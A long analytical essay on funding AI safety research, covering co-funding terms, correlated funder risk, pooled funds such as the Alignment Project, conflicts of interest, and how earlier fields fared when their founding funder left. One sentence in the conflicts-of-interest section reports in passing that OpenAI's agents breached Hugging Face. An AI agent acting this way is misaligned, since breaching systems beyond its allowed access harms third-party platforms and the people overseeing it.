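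Coefficient Giving has trouble making this kind of threat believable. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other funders and that Coefficient was unlikely to be "overwhelmingly dominant" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But that same month, Resolution announced its $160 million grant with Coefficient as the only initial funder. Other donors could reasonably conclude that Coefficient will pay alone for work it likes.

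Free riding does not always harm the field. Suppose two donors with similar aims have $2 million a year each, and there are two good programs. The programs get the same money whether the donors take one each or split the cost of both, but splitting means that both donors have to review both programs. If one donor leaves, one program closes under separate funding, while under shared funding both shrink to five people, half their original size. Sharing is better if five people can keep a subject alive until more money arrives, which is probably true of theoretical work. It may be worse for a program that runs large experiments and can do little with half a team.

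### What fundraising experiments found

Charities often use matching offers to attract donors. In *Matched fundraising*, the economists Huck and Rasul (2011) tested whether these offers work. With the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, they mailed 14,000 regular opera-goers a letter about a charitable project and randomly varied the offer. Some recipients learned only that a large donor was already supporting the project, while others were promised that this donor would add 50% or 100% to each gift. A control group received a letter that didn't mention the donor.

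Simply announcing a large lead gift often works better than using it to match donations, according to Huck in *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*. People take a large gift as a sign that the project is good. A match has the same effect, but it also lets donors reach their goal for less. Someone who wants the project to have €100 can give €50 and let the lead donor add the rest. If the lead donor would have given the money anyway, the project ends up with less in total.

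Huck advises charities to announce large gifts that have already arrived. A charity that still wants a match should apply it only above a threshold, such as a little more than the donor's previous gift. In the imaginary program, if a foundation gave $200,000 last year, the founding funder might match only the part of this year's grant above that amount.

Matching works better among people with low incomes. In an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, it raised total giving by 37%. Huck's explanation is that poorer donors are much more sensitive to the price of giving, which is what they pay for a charity to receive one more dollar.

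Wealthy donors are a closer comparison for AI safety funders. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* reports a field experiment with more than 5,000 of them during a university's fundraising campaign. Signs of a program's quality influenced their giving, but its price did not matter much. The experiment led donors to give more, but it did not persuade people who would otherwise have given nothing, and the response often came late. The university gained $30 million in additional donations. For a seeded program, this suggests approaching donors who already support AI safety, showing them good evidence of the program's quality, and starting early.

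The results apply only partly to institutional funders. Foundation staff can evaluate a program themselves, so they learn less from another funder's gift than an opera-goer does. The opera could also use almost any additional gift, while a program with $2 million from one funder may have no use for more, so a lead gift should leave a visible gap in the budget. The opera letters also did not include the kind of conditional pledge that determines whether a program exists at all. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that a match always attracts extra money, but they provide little evidence about bargaining between two foundations.

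### Why the number of funders misleads

Suppose two funders each pay half of the imaginary program's budget, and each has a 30% chance of leaving within three years. If p is that chance and r is the correlation between their decisions, then:

chance that both leave = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one funder's decision doesn't help you predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same decision.

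| Correlation | Both leave | Exactly one leaves | Both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.5 | about 20% | 21% | about 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The program loses an average of 30% of its income in every row, and correlation changes only how likely losses of different sizes are. With two independent funders, the program will often lose half its staff, whereas with two perfectly correlated funders it either loses nothing or closes.

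Adding funders helps surprisingly little if the same event could make them all leave. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a financial slump that makes every funder leave, and each funder may also leave for its own reasons, which brings its total chance of leaving to 30%. With two such funders, the chance that both leave is about 18%. With five, the chance that all leave is still about 15%, compared with about 0.2% if the five were independent.

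A program would do better with two funders that have little in common. If the correlation between their departures is 0.1, both leave about 11% of the time, which is less often than all five funders leave in the slump example. The founding funder should therefore ask why a prospective partner might leave before asking how many partners the program has.

Some correlation between funders' decisions to leave is harmless. If they all leave because somebody has answered the research question, the program should end. But funders in a small field also consult the same advisers and read each other's evaluations, so one mistaken judgment can lead them all to leave.

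### Donors whose money depends on AI companies

AI safety's private donors increasingly get their wealth from one company, Anthropic. It reached a record valuation of $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. According to Pollard, its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

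Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. This removed a financial interest, but the money available for grants may still depend on AI valuations.

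Manifund forecasts that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation will together provide almost 70% of AI safety funding in 2026. Even if a program has money from both, a fall in AI company shares could affect the two funders in the same month. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI has become a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning its funding rises and falls with them.

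Anthropic's donation matching is a small example of the problem. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares with more shares, and for early staff the match could be three to one. At that rate, a gift of shares worth $100,000 would bring charities $400,000. If the share price halves before anyone sells, the gift and the match both lose half their value.

However, a fall in share prices need not end a small program. If the founders' shares lost 90% of their value, their pledge would still be worth $11 billion, and $2 million a year is a tiny part of that. Donors are more likely to stop making new commitments while prices are falling, or to decide to fund something else, since nonprofits in global health and animal welfare also hope for this money.

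Promised money can also arrive late or not at all. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The field already lost one fortune when the cryptocurrency business of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruism donor, collapsed in fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity in the same movement, says the movement's members learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They could still repeat the mistake by relying on five funders whose money comes from two companies.

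A government is a useful partner for a funder whose wealth is in technology shares, because governments pay from taxes and usually withdraw for different reasons, such as an election or a budget cut. An endowment that sold its technology shares years ago would also be suitable.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a pooled fund backed by governments, companies and charities, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller donors. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also invited others to join.

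By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the new money, and Microsoft, an Australian government body and others also joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that AISI already had a working grant process and a large set of expert-reviewed proposals. This fits the finding that donors respond to signs of quality. It also shows that a pool can add a new donor without asking every grantee to apply again.

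The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Institute staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The fund supported 60 projects in eight countries, fewer than 8% of the applications, in fields from economics to cognitive science. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and averaged £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to grants.

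A second round was due to open that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but it did not. By August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had announced on its web page *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The page listed 16 backers.

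The people who ran the project had left in the meantime. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and planned to keep advising AISI. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of AISI's alignment team also left for Resolution, which launched in June. AISI still has an alignment team. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Current openings* advertised for someone to lead one of its areas of work and invited potential research directors to express interest. AISI remains responsible for the Alignment Project, but there seems to be no public announcement of who leads it now.

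AISI gave no reason on the project's page for the missing round. The timing suggests the departures contributed, though they may not have caused it. The fund had 16 backers but only one administrator, and a few people did much of the work. A pool needs a second institution that could run the next round if the first can't, just as a sponsored program needs a successor sponsor.

Pooling money also protects the fund more than it protects the grantees. If OpenAI had left before the second round, the fund would have lost about a fifth of its money. But because the 16 donors pay through one pool, a research team that depends on an Alignment Project grant in effect has a single funder. It loses all of its income when the grant ends, unless the pool runs another round or someone else steps in.

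Resolution can spend a small part of its grant on outside research, so it may eventually support some of the teams the Alignment Project funded, but all of that money would come from Coefficient Giving.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation and FAR.AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped start the Carnegie Mellon lab, began with $15 million from one donor. In June 2026 it opened a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. The partners offered up to $10 million for research on the risks when many AI agents, working for different people, interact.

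Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets two levels of funding for projects lasting one or two years: up to $300,000, and $300,000 to $1 million. At the maximum amounts, the fund would pay for ten large projects or 33 small ones. Schmidt Sciences manages the process, which spares the foundation much of the administration. The partners planned to announce the awards in the fall, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

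The joint call gives the foundation's subject more than one source of money, which matters most when judging whether a research question survives. It helps the foundation itself less, because the $10 million is for outside researchers. If its original donor left, the foundation would still need someone to pay its staff. The grants are also short, so a researcher who starts with one in early 2027 would need new money by early 2029 at the latest.

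FAR.AI used parallel grants instead. The $30 million it secured in 2025 came mainly from five funders, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, having several funders helps it offer long-term jobs, keep its research independent and survive changes in funding.

That is plausible, but FAR.AI did not give each funder's share. If one provided $24 million and the other four $1.5 million each, losing the largest would be almost as bad as losing a sole funder. FAR.AI also planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. An organization that hires as many people as its combined grants can support has to cut jobs when any of them ends. Having several funders protects it only if it keeps some money in reserve or hires more slowly than its income allows.

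### A program with the National Science Foundation

In 2023, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures joined NSF in a program for university and nonprofit research on safe machine learning. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which passed the money on to researchers. That was a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to award over two years.

The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered grants of up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and test whether it did. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year. The first round came to $10.9 million, according to NSF's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

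The program seems to have ended after the two planned rounds. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) now marks the program as archived. Some awards lasted up to four years, so the final projects could run into 2028. This outcome would disappoint a donor that hoped to persuade NSF to adopt the subject permanently. The program may still have served a donor that wanted to bring university researchers into AI safety, depending on how many stay in the subject when their awards end.

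The $5 million brought the subject to the attention of researchers who watch for NSF calls and may never have heard of Open Philanthropy, so it probably had benefits beyond the funding itself. Whether it increased total funding is less certain, since NSF might have spent some of its $15 million on similar research anyway.

Grants that pass through another funder can also hide how much a program depends on one donor. A university lab with one award from this NSF program and one direct grant from Open Philanthropy has two funders on paper, but Open Philanthropy also supplied part of the NSF money. A program counting its funders should trace each grant back as far as it can.

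### Company money and independent research

AI companies can afford to fund safety research, but they have an interest in what it finds. When OpenAI gave its grant to the Alignment Project, the first round was well protected from the company's influence. Experts had already reviewed the proposals, and OpenAI says its money only increased the number of these projects that AISI could fund. A later round would have been harder to protect. Organizers hoping for another £5.6 million might have hesitated over a project likely to embarrass OpenAI, even if nobody at the company had asked them to.

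A company can also influence the subject of a call. The joint call on AI agents drew on three papers, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Google DeepMind knows a lot about such agents, so its advice is valuable. But people outside the partnership can't easily tell whether the organizers left out a topic because a company disliked it.

This matters because, as Resolution's founders argue, safety research inside AI companies already covers too few approaches. Irving, who used to work at DeepMind, blames this partly on company culture and groupthink. If companies fund mostly the ideas that already appeal to them, outside researchers may pursue the same strategies instead of finding new ones. OpenAI makes a similar case for outside research and says it wants to support ideas that may not fit any single organization's plans.

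Refusing company money does not guarantee independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that disliked AISI's work could restrict access to its models without withdrawing any funding. This risk is smaller for a theoretical program than for one that tests the latest models.

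Philanthropic funders can have conflicts of interest too. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan reports, so its survival did not depend on OpenAI. But one of Coefficient's main donors was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because it appoints OpenAI's board and owns about a quarter of the company.

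NSF's rules offer a good model for any donor with an interest in the results. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but NSF made the decisions. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, and researchers had to acknowledge the donors in their publications. A company donor could accept the same terms, along with a rule that it can't delay or prevent publication.

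Nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too. One of the 60 Alignment Project grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board. AISI says that reviewers and a moderation board, not the advisory board, selected the grants, and Bengio is an obvious choice as both adviser and grantee. In a field this small, a pooled fund will often receive applications from people it also needs as advisers, so it should publish who withdrew from which decisions.

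### Terms for the imaginary program

The founding funder could offer $800,000 a year instead of $2 million and look for three partners before starting the imaginary program. A government agency might give $600,000, and two smaller donors $300,000 each. If the founding funder left, the remaining $1.2 million would support six people, the same number as in the program's independent charity. If the agency left instead, the program could keep seven people.

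The founding funder can make its offer conditional on other funders committing the remaining $1.2 million, but the condition needs a deadline. Six months gives a foundation time to review the program, though some government grants take longer. If nobody has joined by then, the funder learns, before the program hires anyone, that it has no other supporters. The funder can still pay for everything if it thinks the work is important enough, but should then expect to remain the only funder for a long time.

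If one partner leaves, the others should still have to pay until their own terms end, and each should give 12 months' notice if it does not intend to renew. The partners can also agree to accept the same annual report. If a report takes two weeks to write, four separate ones would take a researcher eight weeks a year.

The founding funder saves $3.6 million over three years compared with the original seed grant. It could set aside $600,000 of this to replace any one partner's contribution for up to a year. The agreement should state that limit and allow only one such payment. Otherwise the partners may expect the founding funder to cover every departure, and each will have less reason to stay.

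## What happened to earlier research fields when their founding funder left

The notice periods and spending limits in a co-funding agreement are based on the assumption that a planned departure does less harm than a sudden one. Several foundations have left research fields they did much to create, usually after years of preparation. NSF has also ended its support for dozens of university centers on a fixed schedule. These cases cover longer periods than most AI safety programs have lasted, but the funders wrote or commissioned much of the record.

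### Biomedical engineering after the Whitaker Foundation

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who built a large electrical connector company, left money for a foundation when he died in 1975. He suggested that it spend everything within 40 years, because he disliked bureaucracy and did not want his name on an institution that might drift from his wishes. The foundation chose to fund biomedical engineering. It had awarded $825 million to colleges and universities by the time it closed in June 2006, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006).

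The foundation's governing committee decided in 1991 when the foundation would close, and it raised spending to $70 million a year, as Bloom reported in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (2005). The foundation began announcing its plans in the second half of the 1990s, so universities had at least six years' notice of the closure, although the final round of grants came in 2003.

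Whitaker put much of its money into departments, which, like faculty lines, can survive on a university's own budget. It asked universities to match or nearly match its grants, hoping they would keep paying after it left. Boston University added $18 million to a five-year award of $14 million, as Craig reported in *Biomedical engineering thrives on $14M Whitaker grant* (2003).

From the mid-1990s the Whitaker Foundation also approached other funders, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation began making grants in the field. In 2000 NIH, the medical research agency, opened an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. The institute planned to give $270 million in grants in 2006, almost four times what Whitaker had been spending each year.

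The biomedical engineering departments lasted. The United States had 22 in the early 1990s and later had 80, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, an admiring account that draws on the Whitaker Foundation's own history. Whitaker supported about 30 departments, so at least 28 of the 58 new ones opened without its direct help. Its president, Peter Katona, thought its grants had encouraged those universities too, but the universities may also have been responding to demand from students and industry, and might have opened departments anyway.

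Shu Chien, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Diego, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the field would have developed without Whitaker but would have taken 20 years longer. If he is right, the foundation sped up the field's growth but was not essential to it, which made it much safer for the foundation to leave.

New researchers probably lost the most. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last Whitaker research grants in 2003, thought NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund the work because Irvine had a short track record and little data. Work under the Whitaker grant produced results that could support an NIH application. After 2003, a new professor like Irvine had to find another donor or propose something safer. As the foundation closed, the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* reported fears of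 a large funding gap.

Some researchers also worried that Whitaker had trained more bioengineers than the field could employ. Katona sometimes shared the concern, but the foundation's staff pointed to a government forecast that bioengineering jobs would grow by 31% through 2012. That forecast can't show how many of the people Whitaker trained found work in the field.

### Conflict resolution and cybersecurity at the Hewlett Foundation

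The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million between 1984 and 2004 on conflict resolution, the study and practice of negotiation and mediation. It and other large foundations helped build 18 university centers, as well as professional associations and organizations of practitioners, according to its *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*. That account does not record when grantees learned that Hewlett was leaving or what happened to the centers.

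At least two of the university programs outlived the funding. Syracuse University's center opened in 1986 with a Hewlett grant and appointed a new director in 2009, five years after the final grants, according to SourceWatch's *Program for the Advancement of Research on Conflict and Collaboration*. The CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings* lists George Mason University's institute as one of Hewlett's theory centers. The institute has since become a school with its own undergraduate degree.

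Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 18 centers survive. Two survivors are poor evidence about the rest, because a center that still exists has a website and a director who can answer questions, while one that closed in 2006 may have left almost no trace.

Hewlett's next attempt to build a field has a better record. From 2014 to 2023 it spent $163.6 million on cyber policy, which covers computer security, privacy, encryption and internet governance. The foundation planned from the start to end the program, but in 2017 it renewed the funding for five years with $50 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*.

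Hewlett's program opened with one-time grants of $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, so these universities could plan from the start for the money to run out. Hewlett later chose a few think tanks for larger, longer and more flexible grants, and paid consultants to help grantees raise funds before it left. In 2022 and 2023 it gave $5 million to $6 million each to four institutions that mainly serve minority students. Some people in the field wished it had done so sooner, because the new grantees had little time to use the contacts and training that came with the money.

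Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (October 2023), which the foundation commissioned, concluded that the university programs were in a good position to continue but that the think tanks might not have enough funding. The difference makes sense because students and universities help pay for degree programs, while think tanks have to find another donor. However, the evaluation came out two months before the exit and relied heavily on interviews with grantees and foundation staff, so it recorded what they expected to happen.

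Some interviewees thought Hewlett had made its own exit harder. They believed that other funders would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners early on, and that its large first grants may have convinced those funders their money wasn't needed. Co-funding tries to solve this free-rider problem. The evaluators also saw a case for Hewlett's approach, since few foundations will take a financial risk on work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure.

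In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the foundation claimed only partial credit, concluding that it had both generated interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that arose independently. Interest would almost certainly have grown in those ten years without Hewlett, given the number of serious cyberattacks.

### Marine microbiology at the Moore Foundation

The Moore Foundation began funding research on ocean microbes in 2004, when the subject had no dedicated source of money. The foundation spent more than $240 million on individual scientists, team projects and new tools. In December 2018 it told grantees that the program would end in 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How a Major Research Funder Decided to Wrap Up its Longest-Running Science*.

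An outside evaluation earlier that year had found that the program achieved its goals. Its expert panel recommended that Moore keep building on the results, but the foundation decided to leave, partly because other funders had arrived, including the Simons Foundation, the Schmidt Ocean Institute and new NSF programs. Virginia Armbrust, an oceanographer who had received Moore grants for years, already had money from Simons, NSF and NASA, so losing Moore's grants was less of a threat to her.

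The evaluation also reported a complaint that large, repeated grants had divided the field into "haves" and "have-nots". When a funder that concentrates its money this way leaves, most of the field loses nothing, but the groups it favored may have built laboratories that only grants of that size can support.

Moore largely stayed in the area, however. It soon planned a nine-year, $140 million program on how aquatic microbes live together with other organisms. That is about $16 million a year, compared with roughly $14 million for the old program. Some grantees could move from one program to the other, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when a founding funder stops paying. A count of papers, students and funders in marine microbiology ten years after 2021 would be more useful.

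### NSF's Engineering Research Centers

NSF's Engineering Research Centers program is closer to an experiment, because NSF funds many university centers on the same terms and then stops. Each center brings researchers and companies together around a technology such as power electronics or living tissue. NSF pays for ten years (formerly 11), reduces the payments in the last two, and expects the center to support itself afterward.

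*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) surveyed the directors of all 33 centers whose funding from the program had ended, and 26 replied. Of the 33 centers, 27 still operated on campus, though two of these had shrunk to one or two professors. The other six had closed, including an MIT center that had merged into its successor.

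The share that survived depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as survival | Centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The center still operates on campus | 27 of 33 | 82% |
| It also keeps the mix of research, teaching and industrial work that defined the program | 23 of 33 | 70% |
| The same, if six awards that never reached the end of their term count as failures | 23 of 39 | 59% |
| Its funding is at least as high as before | Not stated | Under 20% |

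The third row is a pessimistic estimate. NSF had made 54 awards by 2009. Of these, 15 were still running and 33 had run their full term, so six are missing from the survey. Some of the six may be second awards to the same center, but others probably lost their funding early, and a fair survival rate should include those centers.

NSF had supplied between a third and a half of a typical center's income. After it left, 62% of the surviving centers lost professors, 57% had fewer graduate students, and 70% had fewer undergraduates. Most no longer employed an education director. A few centers had grown much larger, one to $50 million a year, but the median center had only about $2 million, the same as the imaginary program.

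The research changed too. Centers had used NSF's money for what was hardest to fund elsewhere, mainly basic research, shared facilities, undergraduates and work with schools. Companies would pay for short, practical projects but seldom for long-term ones. Directors spent more time raising money and less on research. About two-thirds of the surviving centers reported a change in their overall field of research or industry. Some change is healthy after ten years, but a center could survive as an organization and still stop working on the one question its original funder cared about.

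The survey seems at first to support early planning. The first centers spent much of their last years applying to NSF for a second award, and only three succeeded. Later centers knew that this rarely worked, and NSF required them to write a business plan for independence halfway through their funding. In the survey's list, only eight of the 14 centers from the first four intakes survived, compared with all 19 from later intakes.

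But by 2010 the early centers had been without their founding funder for 10 to 15 years, and the later ones for nine years at most. Some of the 19 may have closed since then. A sample of 33 centers is too small to show how much of the difference came from better planning and how much from having had less time to fail.

Three-quarters of the directors thought NSF had been too optimistic about centers supporting themselves, but 60% agreed that ten years was long enough to establish a center. They objected to the sudden end of the funding, even though NSF had already reduced its payments for two years. If a founding funder plans a short taper, its grantees are likely to object in much the same way.

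### Industry–university centers

A second NSF program supports smaller centers in which companies pay an annual fee, usually $30,000 to $50,000, and share the results. *Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) summarizes Lindsey McGowen's follow-up of all 70 centers that no longer received NSF money. More than 75% were still operating a year after the money ended, and about two-thirds were still operating when McGowen contacted them, in some cases more than 20 years later. NSF's website had claimed that over 80% continued successfully, according to *Predictors of Graduated I/UCRC Success*, a set of slides on the same research.

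The two figures suggest that centers are most likely to close in the first year. Nearly a quarter had closed by the end of that year, and only about another tenth closed in all the years that followed. Some centers had already failed before their first award ran out, so the end of NSF's money did not cause every closure.

The surviving centers had about as many projects, members and graduates as centers that NSF still funded, and a similar income. The Engineering Research Centers did worse on these measures, probably because they had depended on NSF for more of their work. An industry–university center with several campuses received about $220,000 a year from NSF and had to collect at least $300,000 from companies, so its main supporters stayed when NSF left.

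McGowen also found that a center was more likely to survive if it had completed its first NSF award, had a larger budget in its final year of NSF support, and left NSF when American companies were spending more on research. Together, these factors explained only half of the variation in survival.

Gray and colleagues turned to case studies to explain the rest. In four centers that failed, they found weak planning for the end of the grant, universities that withdrew support, the lack of a doctoral program, and directors who left without a suitable successor. One problem often led to another. Two other centers survived by becoming different kinds of organization. At Villanova University, a new director took over a declining center after its founder died and replaced the shared research with contracts for individual clients. Ohio State University's welding center became an independent nonprofit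 that now does about $25 million of research a year.

### Did planning make the difference?

Departments, centers and degree programs often continue after the founding funder leaves, and most of these funders planned their departure. This evidence seems encouraging, but the same pattern could appear even if planning had no effect.

Funders choose fields they expect to grow, and tend to leave when those fields are doing well. Moore decided when to leave based partly on whether the program had met its goals and other funders had arrived. A field in that condition would probably have survived a sudden exit too. Foundations that left a field because it was failing had less reason to give years of notice or commission an evaluation.

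Failures are also less likely to be written up. Suppose half of all fields survive their founding funder's exit, and somebody publishes an account of 90% of the survivors but only 30% of the others. Then 75% of the published cases will be successes (0.45 ÷ 0.60), although the true rate is 50%. The NSF studies are less prone to this bias than the foundation cases because they started from complete lists of centers.

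Evaluations often end too early as well. The Moore and Sloan foundations gave three universities $12.5 million each for five years of data science, starting in 2014. Katz's *Evaluation of the Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments* appeared in February 2019, as the five years were ending. Funders want to know what a program achieved while their staff still remember it, so few pay for another evaluation a decade later.

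Growing demand is the most serious rival explanation. Biomedical engineering gained a large NIH institute, cyberattacks made cyber policy urgent, and the industry–university centers lasted longer if NSF's support ended while companies were spending freely on research. Conversely, an Engineering Research Center closed partly because the semiconductor industry cut its support for university work on silicon.

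A steel research center at the Colorado School of Mines kept its industrial members and eventually expanded while the steel industry was shrinking and becoming more international, so demand doesn't fully explain which centers last. Gray and colleagues credit the center's strong, continuous leadership.

Planning and demand can also work together. Whitaker could not have created NIH's bioengineering budget alone, but it had helped train many of the people who could compete for that money and had supported departments that could employ them. Without that planning, the field might have had less use for the money. A fair test would compare fields whose funder gave warning before leaving with similar fields whose funder did not, but no one seems to have done this yet.

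For now, it is more reasonable to credit a field's survival to planning that secured another source of income than to long notice alone. Biomedical engineering had both. Hewlett's think tanks knew for years that the foundation would leave, but the evaluators still doubted that they could replace its money.

More cases of founding funders leaving should become available. *Exit Strategies* (2017), a journal issue on the subject, cites an estimate that 19% of family foundations established between 2010 and 2014 planned to spend all their money, compared with 3% of those created before 1970.

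### What practitioners advise

Several studies have asked people who have been through a funder's exit how to do it well. Their advice is professional judgment, and the studies did not test whether funders who followed it got better results. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2017) is based on interviews with funders and grantees who had been through an exit or were in the middle of one, each of whom was asked to suggest other people to interview. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it can miss grantees who closed down and lost touch with the field.

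Advice on funder exits is fairly consistent. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *When Shift Happens* recommends that funders be open about their plans, treat grantees with respect, pay attention to fairness and help the work continue. It also warns that a funder's power and distance from the work can shield it from the consequences of a bad exit. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* suggests using the program's original theory of how it would achieve change to decide what to keep. It concludes that a funder can leave without undoing what a program has accomplished, though leaving is always difficult.

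People who ran NSF's centers give more specific instructions. The ERC Association's *What to Expect*, part of a manual for center directors, tells them to start planning seriously by the third year of ten and to have a business plan by the fifth. Scaled to its three-year grant, the imaginary program would start planning seriously by about the 11th month and have a business plan by the 18th.

The association's *Life After NSF* adds that researchers, staff, companies and university administrators should all help make the plan. Williams and Lewis found that most centers with a successful transition had involved all these groups in planning. But good directors probably involve more people and raise more money, so the consultation may not have caused the success.

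### How far this applies to AI safety

The Whitaker Foundation closed 15 years after it chose its closing date, and NSF supported its engineering centers for a decade. AI safety programs usually have much less time. If a line of AI safety research has a 5% chance each year of becoming pointless, it has a 46% chance of still being useful after 15 years. If the yearly risk is 30%, that chance falls below 1%. A 15-year handover is therefore reasonable only for someone who expects AI to develop slowly.

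Other research fields have also depended on one donor. Moore was the only funder of its subject for many years, and Whitaker was for a time the only American institution that gave biomedical engineering organized support. But biomedical engineering could then turn to NIH, which already had a huge budget for medical research and could open a new institute for bioengineering.

No comparable funder has emerged to take over AI safety, since neither NSF nor AI Forge has offered it lasting support. A successor would also need a large budget, because Coefficient Giving expects to commit more to the field in 2026, in nominal dollars, than Whitaker awarded in its whole existence.

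Company hiring has mixed effects. People trained in cyber policy faced low demand for their skills, and some bioengineers feared the same, but AI safety researchers can often find well-paid jobs in industry. This makes the careers test easier to pass if they keep working on safety. But the training test becomes harder to pass if companies hire the people who would have taught the next group. Biomedical engineering had dozens of departments that could replace a professor who left for industry, while a nonprofit with ten researchers may have nobody else who can supervise a student.

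The survival rates of NSF's centers are probably too optimistic for a program with a single funder. Those centers belonged to universities and lost between a third and a half of their income when NSF left, but a program funded entirely by a seed grant would lose all of it. Under the co-funding terms suggested for the imaginary program, the founding funder would pay 40% of the budget, so the program would lose about the same share of its income as the NSF centers did.
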